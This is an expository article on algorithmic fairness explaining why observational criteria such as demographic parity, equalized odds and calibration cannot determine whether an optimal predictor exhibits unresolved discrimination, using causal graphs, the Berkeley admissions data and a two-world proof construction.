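# Why observational data alone cannot show whether an optimal predictor discriminates

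## Predictors, fairness criteria and causal graphs

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use statistical predictions to make many decisions about people. A lender estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a court's risk tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss the next hearing. Anti-discrimination law forbids many of these institutions from treating people differently because of race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to turn that prohibition into conditions that an auditor could check.

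Most proposed fairness criteria use only recorded data about each person's group, score and outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, described two scenarios that produce identical data but seem to call for different judgements about the same score. No criterion based only on such data can distinguish them, however much data is collected. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, restated the problem in causal terms. They proved that such criteria cannot, in general, determine whether a protected attribute influences a predictor through a causal path that nobody has accepted as legitimate, even when the predictor is the most accurate one possible.

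### A lending example

Suppose a bank has records on 1,000 past borrowers. For each borrower it knows a protected attribute A, a characteristic on which its decisions are not supposed to depend. Let A be marital status, which is protected under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. We use marital status because it is easy to imagine causes running in either direction, which will matter later. The bank also knows the label Y it wants to predict, where Y = 1 if the borrower repaid and Y = 0 if not, and features X, the other information available when it decides. A real lender would have many features, but for simplicity X here is only household income, high (X = 1) or low (X = 0).

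| Marital status (A) | Income (X) | Repaid (Y = 1) | Defaulted (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married (1) | High | 360 | 40 |
| Married (1) | Low | 60 | 40 |
| Unmarried (0) | High | 180 | 20 |
| Unmarried (0) | Low | 180 | 120 |

A predictor R is the output of any rule that takes the features, and perhaps A, as inputs. It may be a yes-or-no decision or a score that is higher for people more likely to repay.

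Dividing the eight counts by 1,000 gives an estimate of the joint distribution of A, X and Y, which is the probability of every combination of their values. If R is a fixed function of X and A, these eight probabilities also determine the joint distribution of all four variables. More records would make the estimates more accurate, but each one adds to the count in one of the same eight cells, so even an infinite supply would only make the eight probabilities exact. Recording more features would split the cells more finely, but the result would still be a table of frequencies.

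Hardt and colleagues therefore ignore sampling error and assume that the joint distribution is known. This gives the auditor more information than real lenders usually have, because lenders observe repayment only for people who got a loan. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) discuss this gap, among other problems with the data behind such models, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

### Three observational criteria

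An observational criterion is any test or measure computable from the joint distribution of A, Y, X and R. (Hardt and colleagues use "oblivious" for a narrower class of criteria that don't use X.) Researchers have proposed dozens. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a standard textbook, reduces them to three basic types in its chapter *Classification*: independence, separation and sufficiency. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still treats these three as the prominent ones.

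| Criterion | Formula, for all values r and y | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: R independent of A | P(R = r \| A = 1) = P(R = r \| A = 0) | Both groups receive each score equally often |
| Equalized odds: R independent of A given Y | P(R = r \| Y = y, A = 1) = P(R = r \| Y = y, A = 0) | Among people with the same true outcome, both groups receive each score equally often |
| Calibration by group: Y independent of A given R | P(Y = 1 \| R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 \| R = r, A = 0) | A given score goes with the same repayment rate in both groups |

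Strictly, calibration also requires that the common repayment rate equal the score, so that 90% of people with a score of 0.9 repay. The difference is small because, as *Classification* shows, renaming the score values makes any score that meets the table's condition strictly calibrated.

Now suppose the bank scores its borrowers by income alone, giving 0.9 to those with high income and 0.6 to those with low income. Demographic parity fails, since 80% of married borrowers and 40% of unmarried ones get the high score. Equalized odds also fails, since among borrowers who repaid, 86% of the married ones (360 of 420) and 50% of the unmarried ones (180 of 360) had the high score. Calibration by group holds exactly, since 90% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers repaid, whether married or not.

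This pattern extends beyond the example. When groups differ in their repayment rates and the score leaves some uncertainty about every borrower, no score can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration by group. The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had wrongly rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants rated high risk, roughly equal shares of each race were rearrested. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, the two sides were applying different criteria, and the tool could not have met both with unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. That dispute was about which observational criterion to choose, whereas the result of Hardt and Kilbertus and their colleagues applies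 to every observational criterion.

### The Bayes-optimal score

The Bayes-optimal score R* is the score that predicts Y as well as the available inputs allow. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the conditional probability

r*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a),

which among all functions of the inputs has the smallest expected squared error. In the lending table it equals 0.9 for high-income and 0.6 for low-income borrowers of either marital status. Once the bank knows income, marital status adds nothing, so the income score above was already optimal.

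Why does one number per person suffice for the best decision? Suppose that approving someone who defaults costs the bank c, and that refusing someone who would have repaid costs it g. For an applicant who will repay with probability p, approval has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and refusal an expected cost of pg. Approval is cheaper exactly when

p > c / (c + g).

This comparison depends on the applicant only through p. The total expected cost is a sum over applicants, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each applicant minimizes the total. Other loss functions, including ones that assign a cost or reward to correct decisions, change the cutoff, but the rule is still a cutoff on p provided that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one. Any strictly increasing function of R* works equally well, because the bank can adjust the cutoff to match. The optimal score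 can therefore be expressed in different units, and the proof uses this fact.

Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 82% chance of avoiding serious delinquency on every account. A lender for whom 82% is the right cutoff treats a bad approval as about 4.6 times as costly as a bad refusal (82/18). With that cutoff, the bank in the example would approve everyone with high income and nobody with low income.

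The argument depends on how one counts losses. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it adds up decisions as if they did not affect one another, and gives the same mistake the same weight whoever suffers it. Refusing someone a loan for education may do far more harm than refusing a loan of the same size for a vacation home. These are good reasons to doubt that the threshold rule is best for society, but they do not help an auditor tell whether the rule discriminates.

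If A is among the inputs, or if the features reveal it, the optimal score R* automatically satisfies calibration by group, because people with the same R* have the same chance of repaying whatever their group. An auditor who finds that a score is calibrated therefore learns little beyond the fact that it predicts well. R* generally violates equalized odds when repayment rates differ between groups. A lender who insists on equalized odds then needs a different score, R~, the best one that satisfies that criterion. Hardt and colleagues proved that R~ can be constructed from R* and A alone, though this may require a different cutoff for each group and some randomization.

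### Causal graphs and interventions

In the example, the bank approves 80% of married applicants and 40% of unmarried applicants. This gap could have different causes. Employers may pay married people more, or people with secure incomes may find it easier to marry. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) treats whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination as a causal question, meaning that answering it requires some knowledge of the process behind the data. Stating such a question precisely requires a notation for that process.

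A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means direct causal influence. The arrows may not form a cycle. A directed path is a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, along which one variable can influence another at a distance. Behind the graph stand structural equations, one for each variable:

V = f(direct causes of V, N),

where N is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The equals sign works as it does in a computer program: it assigns a value to the left-hand side. Running the assignments in order produces one simulated person, and running them many times produces a population with a definite joint distribution.

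Take the graph A → X → Y, in which marriage affects income and income affects repayment, with these assignments:

- A is 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0.
- X is 1 with probability 0.8 if A = 1, and with probability 0.4 if A = 0.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if X = 1, and with probability 0.6 if X = 0.

These probabilities reproduce the lending table. For example, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, which corresponds to the 360 married, high-income borrowers who repaid. The predictor R enters the graph as another variable. Kilbertus and colleagues draw arrows into R from its inputs and none out of it, so the income score adds the arrow X → R and creates the directed path A → X → R. Marital status therefore influences the score even though the bank never looks at it. Leaving A out of the inputs does not break such a path or stop a model from reconstructing A from other data. *Classification* gives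 the example of browsing histories, where many site visits together predict a person's gender well even though each visit alone carries almost no information about it. Whether influence through income is objectionable is a separate judgment, which depends on whether income counts as what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable.

An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside the model. It replaces the assignment for A in the equations with A = a and removes the arrows into A from the graph. The remaining assignments then determine everything downstream of A. Intervening differs from conditioning. P(X = 1 | A = 1) is the share of high incomes among married people, whereas P(X = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the share there would be if everyone were married. In the model above, both are 80% because marriage has no causes in the graph and therefore shares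 none with income.

### One table, two answers

Reverse the arrow between marriage and income, so that the graph is A ← X → Y:

- X is 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise 0.
- A is 1 with probability 2/3 if X = 1, and with probability 1/4 if X = 0.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if X = 1, and with probability 0.6 if X = 0.

The married, high-income borrowers who repaid now make up 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the population, as before, and the other seven cells match as well. P(A, X) equals both P(A) × P(X | A) and P(X) × P(A | X), so a model with the arrow in either direction can always produce the same joint distribution. An intervention on A distinguishes the two models, because changing people's marital status has no effect on their incomes when the arrow runs from X to A.

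| Share with high income, and so with the high score | Marriage affects income | Income affects marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Among married people, as observed | 80% | 80% |
| Among unmarried people, as observed | 40% | 40% |
| If everyone were married, do(A = 1) | 80% | 60% |
| If nobody were married, do(A = 0) | 40% | 60% |

Marital status influences the score if marriage affects income, but not if income affects marriage. An auditor could not tell which is the case even with a billion more records, because both processes produce the same proportions in the eight cells.

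The argument depends on whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning that the joint distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. An identifiable quantity has the same value in every causal model that satisfies the assumptions and has that joint distribution. If its value differs between even two such models, the data cannot determine it, and no statistic can reveal its value, because every statistic is the same in both models.

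Identifiability depends on the assumptions made. The research notes *On the Definition of Identifiability* give a common version of the test in which the two models must share a causal graph, which rules out the pair above. If the bank can establish that the graph is A → X → Y, with no hidden common cause of marriage and income, then the effect of marriage on the score can be calculated from the table, at 80% against 40%. But the direction of causation comes from the graph, and the bank needs information from outside the table to establish that graph.

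*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that such pairs are nearly universal. For all structural causal models except a set of measure zero, the joint distribution leaves at least one question about interventions open. The theorem does not imply that every causal question is out of reach, or that an auditor's question about a particular predictor is. To show that the data cannot answer the auditor's question about an optimal score, one has to construct two models with the same data and opposite answers.

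## What unresolved discrimination means

Building two models that give opposite answers requires an exact question. Kilbertus and colleagues developed their question from a dispute about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The figures first seemed to show discrimination against women, but on closer inspection they did not.

### Berkeley admissions in 1973

For the autumn of 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted about 44% of the 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of the 4,321 female applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that this was 277 fewer women than equal admission rates would have produced, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

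They looked for the departments responsible, since individual departments made most of the decisions. Among the 85 that allowed a comparison, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. These results did not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

This happened because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and departments that required more mathematics were generally easier to get into. The six largest departments show the pattern.

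| Department | Applicants | Women among applicants | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| 2 | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| 4 | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| 6 | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of these six departments, but the rate across all six was about 44% for men and 30% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The University of Pennsylvania handout *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* removes the effect of department choice by giving each department the same weight for both sexes, which results in average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

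Bickel and colleagues did something similar for the whole campus. They multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied, and added up the results. This gave an expected 1,433 women, but the departments had admitted 1,493. They concluded that the admissions committees seemed quite fair on the whole, and that the campus-wide gap between men's and women's admission rates came from earlier education and socialization, which steered women towards crowded fields.

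This relied on their stated assumption that male and female applicants within each discipline were equally qualified. If the women who applied to a male-dominated department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates there could hide discrimination.

Pearl later discussed the case in causal terms. Let A be the applicant's sex, X the choice of department and R the admission decision. Sex influences department choice, which influences the decision (A → X → R). Sex may also influence the decision directly (A → R). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment Pearl imagined, in which the women keep their preferred departments but the sex marked on their forms is changed to male. Any change in admissions would come from the direct influence of sex on the decision. Comparing admission rates within departments gives the same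 answer only if no unrecorded factor influences both department choice and admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel.

Pearl asks in a lecture slide published by UCLA why one should compare within departments rather than within groups defined by some other variable. Using pay as an example, he notes that comparing the salaries of equally qualified men and women can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing the qualifications of equally paid men and women. The joint distribution is enough to calculate both comparisons, but choosing between them requires a view about which variables influence which, and which influences are acceptable.

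### The definition

Kilbertus and colleagues include the judgement about acceptability in the graph. They call a variable resolving if A influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Anyone who thinks women's choice of department excuses their lower admission rate is treating department choice as a resolving variable.

Their Definition 1 then has two conditions. A variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if

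- V is not itself a resolving variable, and
- the graph contains at least one directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks.

A variable blocks a path if it lies on the path between the two ends. The arrow A → R has no variable between its ends, so nothing can block it.

At Berkeley, if department choice is resolving, it blocks the path A → X → R, and the decision has unresolved discrimination exactly when the arrow A → R exists. If department choice is not resolving, the path A → X → R is enough for unresolved discrimination, even if no committee ever learns an applicant's sex. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that treating only the direct arrow as discrimination is a strong normative claim, since some departments may have had discriminatory policies or been hostile to women. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness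 Analysis*, connect the choice of whether to treat a variable as resolving to American and European law on disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. Such a practice may still be lawful if the business needs it. They suggest that department choice might be acceptable on similar grounds, but using sex directly would not be.

Under the same definition, the bank's income-based score for borrowers exhibits unresolved discrimination if marriage affects income, unless income counts as resolving. If income affects marriage instead, no directed path runs from marital status to the score, so the score does not exhibit unresolved discrimination, even if income does not count as resolving.

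One resolving variable clears every path that runs through it, including whatever happened earlier on the path. Suppose an engineering department's advertising discourages women from applying:

A → discouragement → X → R.

If department choice X is resolving, it blocks this path, and the admission decision exhibits no unresolved discrimination. The discouragement still does, because A influences it directly and nobody has accepted that influence. Someone who objects to the advertising but accepts applicants' free choices cannot express both views with a single label on X. They would have to leave X unlabeled as resolving or split it into two variables.

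In most applications R does not exist yet, and a designer has to choose its inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using only features that do not exhibit unresolved discrimination. This works because every path from A to R enters R through one of its inputs, and is blocked either by that input, if it is resolving, or by an earlier resolving variable. But the designer has to discard any feature with even one unresolved path, along with all the legitimate information it contains.

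### Why the causal versions of parity and equalized odds are different

If nobody accepts any variable as resolving, R avoids unresolved discrimination only if there is no directed path from A to R. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of demographic parity, but each condition can hold without the other.

In the lending model where income affects marriage, no path leads from A to R, yet the income score fails demographic parity. A score can also satisfy parity when such paths exist. Let X = A + N, where N is noise independent of A, and let the predictor be R = X − A. The graph contains two directed paths from A to R, one direct and one through X, but R equals N, so both groups have the same distribution of scores.

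If the true label Y is the only resolving variable, every directed path from A to R must pass through Y. This requirement is the causal analogue of equalized odds. The same lending model again meets the causal requirement but fails equalized odds.

A medical example shows the opposite. Let Y be 1 for people with a disease and 0 for everyone else, let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let a blood test give the reading

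X = Y + A + N.

Men's readings are one unit higher than those of equally healthy women. A clinic corrects for this by using the score R = X − A, which equals Y + N. Among people with the same Y, only noise affects the score, so equalized odds holds exactly. But neither the path A → X → R nor the path A → R passes through Y, so the corrected score exhibits unresolved discrimination. Most people would probably call the corrected score fair and the uncorrected reading unfair.

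In the medical example, Y can block some paths from A to R because a disease comes before its symptoms. The features a lender uses come before repayment, and R has no arrows out of it, so no directed path from A to R can run through Y. Treating Y as a resolving variable therefore gives the lender no more freedom than having no resolving variables.

Kilbertus conjectures that people who like demographic parity really mean that group membership should not affect the prediction. People who like equalized odds may think that group membership should affect the prediction only through the true outcome. Both ideas are about influence, which statistical independence captures poorly, so it is worth considering causal versions of these criteria.

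### The sceptical and benevolent viewpoints

Definition 1 reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, in which every path from A to R is suspect until a resolving variable justifies it. They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, in which every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that A influences and that people judge an improper basis for prediction. Ideally it is clearly defined and observable. Anyone can change the name on an application form, for example, while changing someone's sex or race is hard even to imagine.

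The sceptical and benevolent viewpoints differ over variables that nobody has labelled as resolving variables or proxies. Suppose referees describe male applicants as brilliant and female applicants as diligent, and committees read their letters. The path from sex through the letter to the decision is unresolved discrimination from the sceptical viewpoint, but acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint until someone declares the letter a proxy.

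Similar variables can also receive opposite labels. Kilbertus gives language skills as an example of a resolving variable, because an employer who is not allowed to discriminate by country of origin may still need staff who speak a certain language. The 2017 paper lists the languages someone speaks at home among the possible proxies.

The benevolent viewpoint has its own path condition. A variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if V is not a proxy and at least one directed path from A to V passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues say "potential" because influences along different paths may cancel. To find out whether any influence remains, they use an intervention. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

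P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

(P means probability outside the brackets and the proxy inside them.) In other words, setting the proxy to a different value for everyone would not change the distribution of scores.

Suppose an employer scores job applicants using an interview mark X. Let A be national origin, and let P be 1 for applicants with a foreign-sounding name and 0 for everyone else. National origin influences both the name and the mark, and the name also influences the mark:

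X = αA + βP + N.

The employer considers scores of the form R = λX + μP. Setting P = p gives

R = (λβ + μ)p + λ(αA + N).

The term with p disappears if μ = −λβ, which leaves R = λ(X − βP). If interviewers take three points off for a foreign-sounding name, then β = −3, and with λ = 1 the employer should use X + 3P, which adds back the three points. The predictor has to use the name to remove its influence, because omitting the name would leave the interviewers' penalty in place. Omitting it is enough when the name influences none of the features.

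The correction also depends on knowing β. The employer cannot find β by comparing the average marks of people with and without foreign-sounding names, because national origin also influences marks in other ways. That influence, αA, remains in the corrected score. This is acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint, but from the sceptical viewpoint it would be acceptable only if a resolving variable blocked the influence.

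### Other ways to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence

Several other notions of fairness address the same problem. To compare them, suppose Berkeley's committees ignored sex, so that sex influenced admission only through department choice. By Definition 1, the decision then exhibits unresolved discrimination if and only if department choice is not resolving.

A direct effect is the influence A still has when the intermediate variables do not respond to the change in A. Carey and Wu (2022) distinguish two versions in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*. The controlled direct effect holds the other variables at chosen values, while the natural direct effect leaves the intermediate variables at the values they would have had without the change. Both are zero in the imagined Berkeley. Unlike Definition 1, a direct effect excludes all influence through intermediate variables, even objectionable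 ones. If committees relied on letters that described men and women differently, sex would have no direct effect on the decision, but the path through the letters would still be unresolved.

Path-specific effects give finer control. The analyst changes A along some paths, leaves it at its original value along the others, and calculates how much the outcome changes. Someone could then object to the path on which advertising discourages women and accept the path on which women prefer other subjects, even though both go through department choice. Carey and Wu describe a version that measures the effect through "redlining attributes", variables the law does not accept as a justification. This version comes close to a numerical form of the benevolent viewpoint. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that judging every path would be more complete, but consider it tedious in practice and argue that labelling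 variables covers most cases of interest.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is about individuals. It requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if that person's protected attribute had been different. For a yes-or-no prediction this means

P(R_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(R_a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a),

where R_a′ is the prediction the person would have received had A been a′. Other features do not stay fixed in this exercise, because the change in A also changes whatever A influences. A woman who applied to English might, as a man, have applied to mechanical engineering and got in.

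Committees that ignored sex would therefore fail this test. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley graph, without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Because sex has no causes in that graph, the women would have been admitted at the men's rate of 44% had they been men. Counterfactual fairness would require the women's actual rate to be 44% too, but it was 35%. Kusner and colleagues, with Berkeley in mind, also proposed a version of the test that exempts chosen paths.

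Even with no resolving variables, Definition 1 sets a stricter requirement than counterfactual fairness. If no directed path leads from A to R, changing A cannot change anyone's prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But a predictor can also be counterfactually fair when such paths exist. For example, if X = A + N and R = X − A, every individual's score stays at N when A changes, even though the paths A → R and A → X → R both exist.

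Kilbertus and colleagues note that Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders had introduced a related idea, "explanatory features", in 2013, without a causal graph. Suppose the bank treats income as an explanatory feature and compares married and unmarried borrowers with the same income. The bank finds no difference, because everyone with the same income gets the same score, and this is true whether marriage affects income or income affects marriage. But income can be a resolving variable only if marriage affects income, because a resolving variable has to lie on a directed path from A.

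### When paths cancel

Definition 1 is about whether a path exists, and a path can exist without any overall effect. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, machismatics and social warfare, to show how a campus-wide measure can hide bias.

| Department | Men who applied | Men it admitted | Women who applied | Women it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 400 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
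| Social warfare | 150 | 0 | 450 | 200 |

The machismatics department admits 50 fewer women than it would if it admitted men and women at equal rates, and the social warfare department admits 50 more. These differences sum to zero in their measure, but both departments use sex in their admissions decisions, so the arrow A → R exists.

A single figure for "the effect of sex on admission" depends on whose applications one averages over. At the men's admission rates, the women would have won 125 places instead of 250, and at the women's rates, the men would have won about 167 instead of 250, so each sex did better under its own rates. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the natural direct effect can also be zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

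Cancellation causes trouble for the repair that Kilbertus and colleagues themselves suggest. Suppose E is a resolving variable and X is a useful feature that A influences both through E and directly:

X = αA + βE + N.

If the predictor cannot use A, their method has to drop X, which also removes the acceptable influence that reaches X through E. If it can use A, the designer can set R = X − αA, which equals βE + N, so A influences the score only through E. This corrected score passes their test, which requires the distribution of R to stay the same when A is changed and E is drawn at random from its usual distribution. But the correction adds an arrow A → R, which nothing can block, so the corrected score still exhibits unresolved discrimination under a literal reading of Definition 1.

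Kilbertus and colleagues define two terms for proxies, one for the existence of a path and one for an influence that remains after cancellation. For resolving variables, they define only the path version, unresolved discrimination. It makes most sense as a warning sign, and they treat it as one, calling unresolved discrimination in a predictor worrisome and in need of further scrutiny. Cancellation also limits what an impossibility proof can establish. Because an unresolved path might carry no net effect, proving that data cannot show whether such a path exists does not prove that data cannot show the size of the effect.

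Even when no effects cancel out, the definition doesn't specify the size or direction of A's effect on R. An arrow A → R exists if changing A could change the decision for some combination of the other inputs. One department out of 101 that used sex to break ties would be enough to create the arrow, as would a department that favoured women. An auditor who needs to know how many people lost a place, or which group they belonged to, has to estimate the effect.

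### Same scores, different verdicts

The answer also depends on which inputs the predictor uses. Suppose every man and no woman in a country spends a year in military service after leaving school, and everyone otherwise works without a break. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, S be years since leaving school, and X be years of work experience. Then X = S − A for every applicant. An employer scores applicants by experience, which everyone accepts as a resolving variable.

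If the employer's program uses experience (X), the only path from A to the score (R) is A → X → R. Experience blocks this path, so there is no unresolved discrimination. If the program instead calculates S − A, every applicant gets the same score as before, but the graph has an arrow A → R, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

The two programs are worth distinguishing because they would treat a man differently if the army exempted him. He would gain a year of experience, and the program that uses X would give him credit for it, while the program that uses S and A would still deduct a year because he is a man. The programs agree only as long as X equals S − A. Still, the difference may never affect anyone, and the employer could make the second program look like the first by calculating S − A in advance, storing the result in a column called "experience" and giving the predictor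 that column.

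## Two causal processes with the same data: the proof

The proof needs two causal models that produce the same data, with the optimal predictor showing unresolved discrimination in one but not the other. Hardt and colleagues built such a pair a year before Kilbertus and colleagues published their definition of unresolved discrimination. Hardt and colleagues first described the two situations in words, because people tend to judge the same score differently in each.

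### Profiling by group and lending by wealth

In Scenario I of Hardt and colleagues, one group has favourable outcomes more often than the other, and a useful feature is related to group membership only through the outcome. This feature might be a driving record for an insurer, or the applicant's financial activity for a lender. Scoring people by their record alone seems fair. But because the groups have different rates of favourable outcomes, a score is more accurate if it also counts group membership, or a surrogate for it such as the languages a family speaks at home. The most accurate score therefore rates two people with the same record differently because of their groups, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a kind of profiling.

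In Scenario II, the useful feature is wealth. One group is richer and repays more often, but people with the same wealth are equally likely to repay regardless of group. The most accurate score ranks people by wealth, which does not seem directly discriminatory. But it violates equalized odds, because one group is richer than the other even among people who repay. A lender who insists on equalized odds has to lower the richer group's scores, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

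The most accurate score, R*, therefore looks suspicious in Scenario I and reasonable in Scenario II. The best score under equalized odds, R~, looks fair in Scenario I, but in Scenario II a lender would have to defend it as a form of affirmative action. Hardt and colleagues state in Proposition 6.1 that both scenarios can produce the same joint distribution of Y, A, R* and R~.

Kilbertus and colleagues turned the two scenarios into causal graphs and used them to prove their Theorem 1. According to the theorem, given a joint distribution of A, Y and some features, and with the resolving variables already chosen, no observational criterion can determine in general whether R* exhibits unresolved discrimination, or whether R~ does.

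"In general" means that no criterion gives the right answer in every case, although one may do so in many. One pair of models with the same data but different answers is enough to prove this, because every criterion is wrong about one of them.

The theorem holds even for optimal scores, which might seem easier to judge than arbitrary ones because they exclude some kinds of harm. For example, a lender can harm a group by ignoring information in its favour, but the resulting score would be less accurate and therefore not optimal.

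### The equations

The two papers number the features differently. Both use X2 for the record, but Kilbertus and colleagues use X1 for wealth, while Hardt and colleagues use X3 for wealth and X1 for the surrogate, which Kilbertus and colleagues leave out. The equations below follow Kilbertus and colleagues' numbering. Scenario I in Hardt and colleagues' paper is the right-hand graph in the later paper, and Scenario II is the left-hand graph. The names "profiling world" and "wealth world" are easier to remember.

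Both A and Y take the values −1 and 1, which keeps the formulas short. Y = 1 means that the person repays, and A = 1 is the group that repays more often. The equations use the logistic function

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

which turns any number into a probability. It has the convenient properties that σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t) and σ(t) / σ(−t) = e^t.

The profiling world has the arrows A → Y, Y → X2, A → X1 and X2 → X1:

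- A is 1 or −1, each with probability 0.5.
- Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), and otherwise −1.
- X2 = Y + N, where N is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- X1 = A + X2.

The wealth world has the arrows A → X1, X1 → Y, A → X2 and X1 → X2:

- A is 1 or −1, each with probability 0.5.
- X1 is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that is itself random: A + 1 with probability σ(2A), and otherwise A − 1.
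- Y is 1 with probability σ(2X1), and otherwise −1.
- X2 = X1 − A.

Since σ(2) is about 0.88, wealth in group 1 varies around a mean of 2 for 88% of people and around 0 for the other 12%. In group −1, it varies around −2 for 88% and around 0 for the other 12%. Someone whose wealth is 0 on this scale has an even chance of repaying.

The equation X1 = A + X2 holds for every person in both worlds, but for different reasons. In the profiling world, group and record determine wealth, which has no effect on repayment. In the wealth world, wealth comes first, and X2 is calculated by subtracting A from it. The difference would matter to a charity that gave people money. Raising X1 from 0 to 1 would raise a person's chance of repaying from 50% to 88% in the wealth world but would not change it in the profiling world.

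The arrow Y → X2 requires Y to come before the record, but repayment comes after it. The lending example still works if Y stands for a lasting trait, such as reliability, that affects the record and later shows in repayment.

### Why the data are the same

Any joint distribution of A, R* and Y is a product of three factors:

P(A, R*, Y) = P(A) × P(R* | A) × P(Y | A, R*).

The proof shows that each factor is the same in both worlds. P(A) is the same because both worlds assign A with the same coin toss. Comparing the other two factors requires finding R* first.

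In the profiling world, A and X2 contain all the recorded information about Y, because X1 is just their sum. The record depends on the group only through Y, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a person repays are

P(Y = 1 | A = a, X2 = x2) / P(Y = −1 | A = a, X2 = x2) = [σ(2a) / σ(−2a)] × [f(x2 − 1) / f(x2 + 1)],

where f is the density of the noise. The first ratio equals e^(2a). Since f(t) is proportional to e^(−t²/2), the second ratio equals

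exp([(x2 + 1)² − (x2 − 1)²] / 2) = e^(2·x2).

The odds are therefore e^(2(a + x2)), and converting them to a probability gives

P(Y = y | A = a, X2 = x2) = σ(2y(a + x2)).

For y = 1, this probability increases with a + x2. The optimal score is therefore R* = A + X2, up to a choice of units, and this sum equals X1.

In the wealth world, Y depends directly on X1 and nothing else. A affects Y only through X1, and X2 has no effect on Y. Once X1 is known, neither A nor X2 helps to predict Y, so

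P(Y = y | X1 = x1, A = a) = σ(2y·x1).

The optimal score is again R* = X1. Because x1 = a + x2, the two formulas give every person the same probability, and the factor P(Y | A, R*) is the same in both worlds.

The third and last factor is P(R* | A). In the profiling world, R* = A + Y + N. For someone with A = a, Y is 1 with probability σ(2a), in which case R* has a normal distribution with mean a + 1. Otherwise Y is −1 and the mean is a − 1. The equation for X1 in the wealth world specifies the same mixture, so this factor is also the same in both worlds.

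All three factors are the same in both worlds, so the joint distribution of A, R* and Y is too. The features cannot distinguish the worlds either, because X1 = R* and X2 = R* − A in both.

In the profiling world, Y determines which of the two bell curves a person's X1 comes from. In the wealth world, a hidden coin toss determines the curve. Y then depends only on X1, and equals 1 with exactly the probability that someone with that X1 came from the upper curve. The completed records do not show whether Y determined the curve or followed from X1.

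Such an exact match requires precisely tuned equations, which violate faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. One referee called the example clear "though artificial" in the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues.

### The best score under equalized odds

The other score in the theorem is R~, which equals X2 in both worlds. In the profiling world, X2 satisfies equalized odds because it varies only because of noise among people with the same Y.

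No other score that satisfies equalized odds does better than X2. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose X2 is above some cutoff. The true positive rate is the share of repayers it approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. Within either group, the density of X2 among repayers divided by its density among defaulters is e^(2·x2), which increases with X2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher true positive rate. The best trade-off between the two rates is the same in both groups. A decision rule that satisfies equalized odds must have the same two rates in both groups, so it cannot beat a single cutoff on X2.

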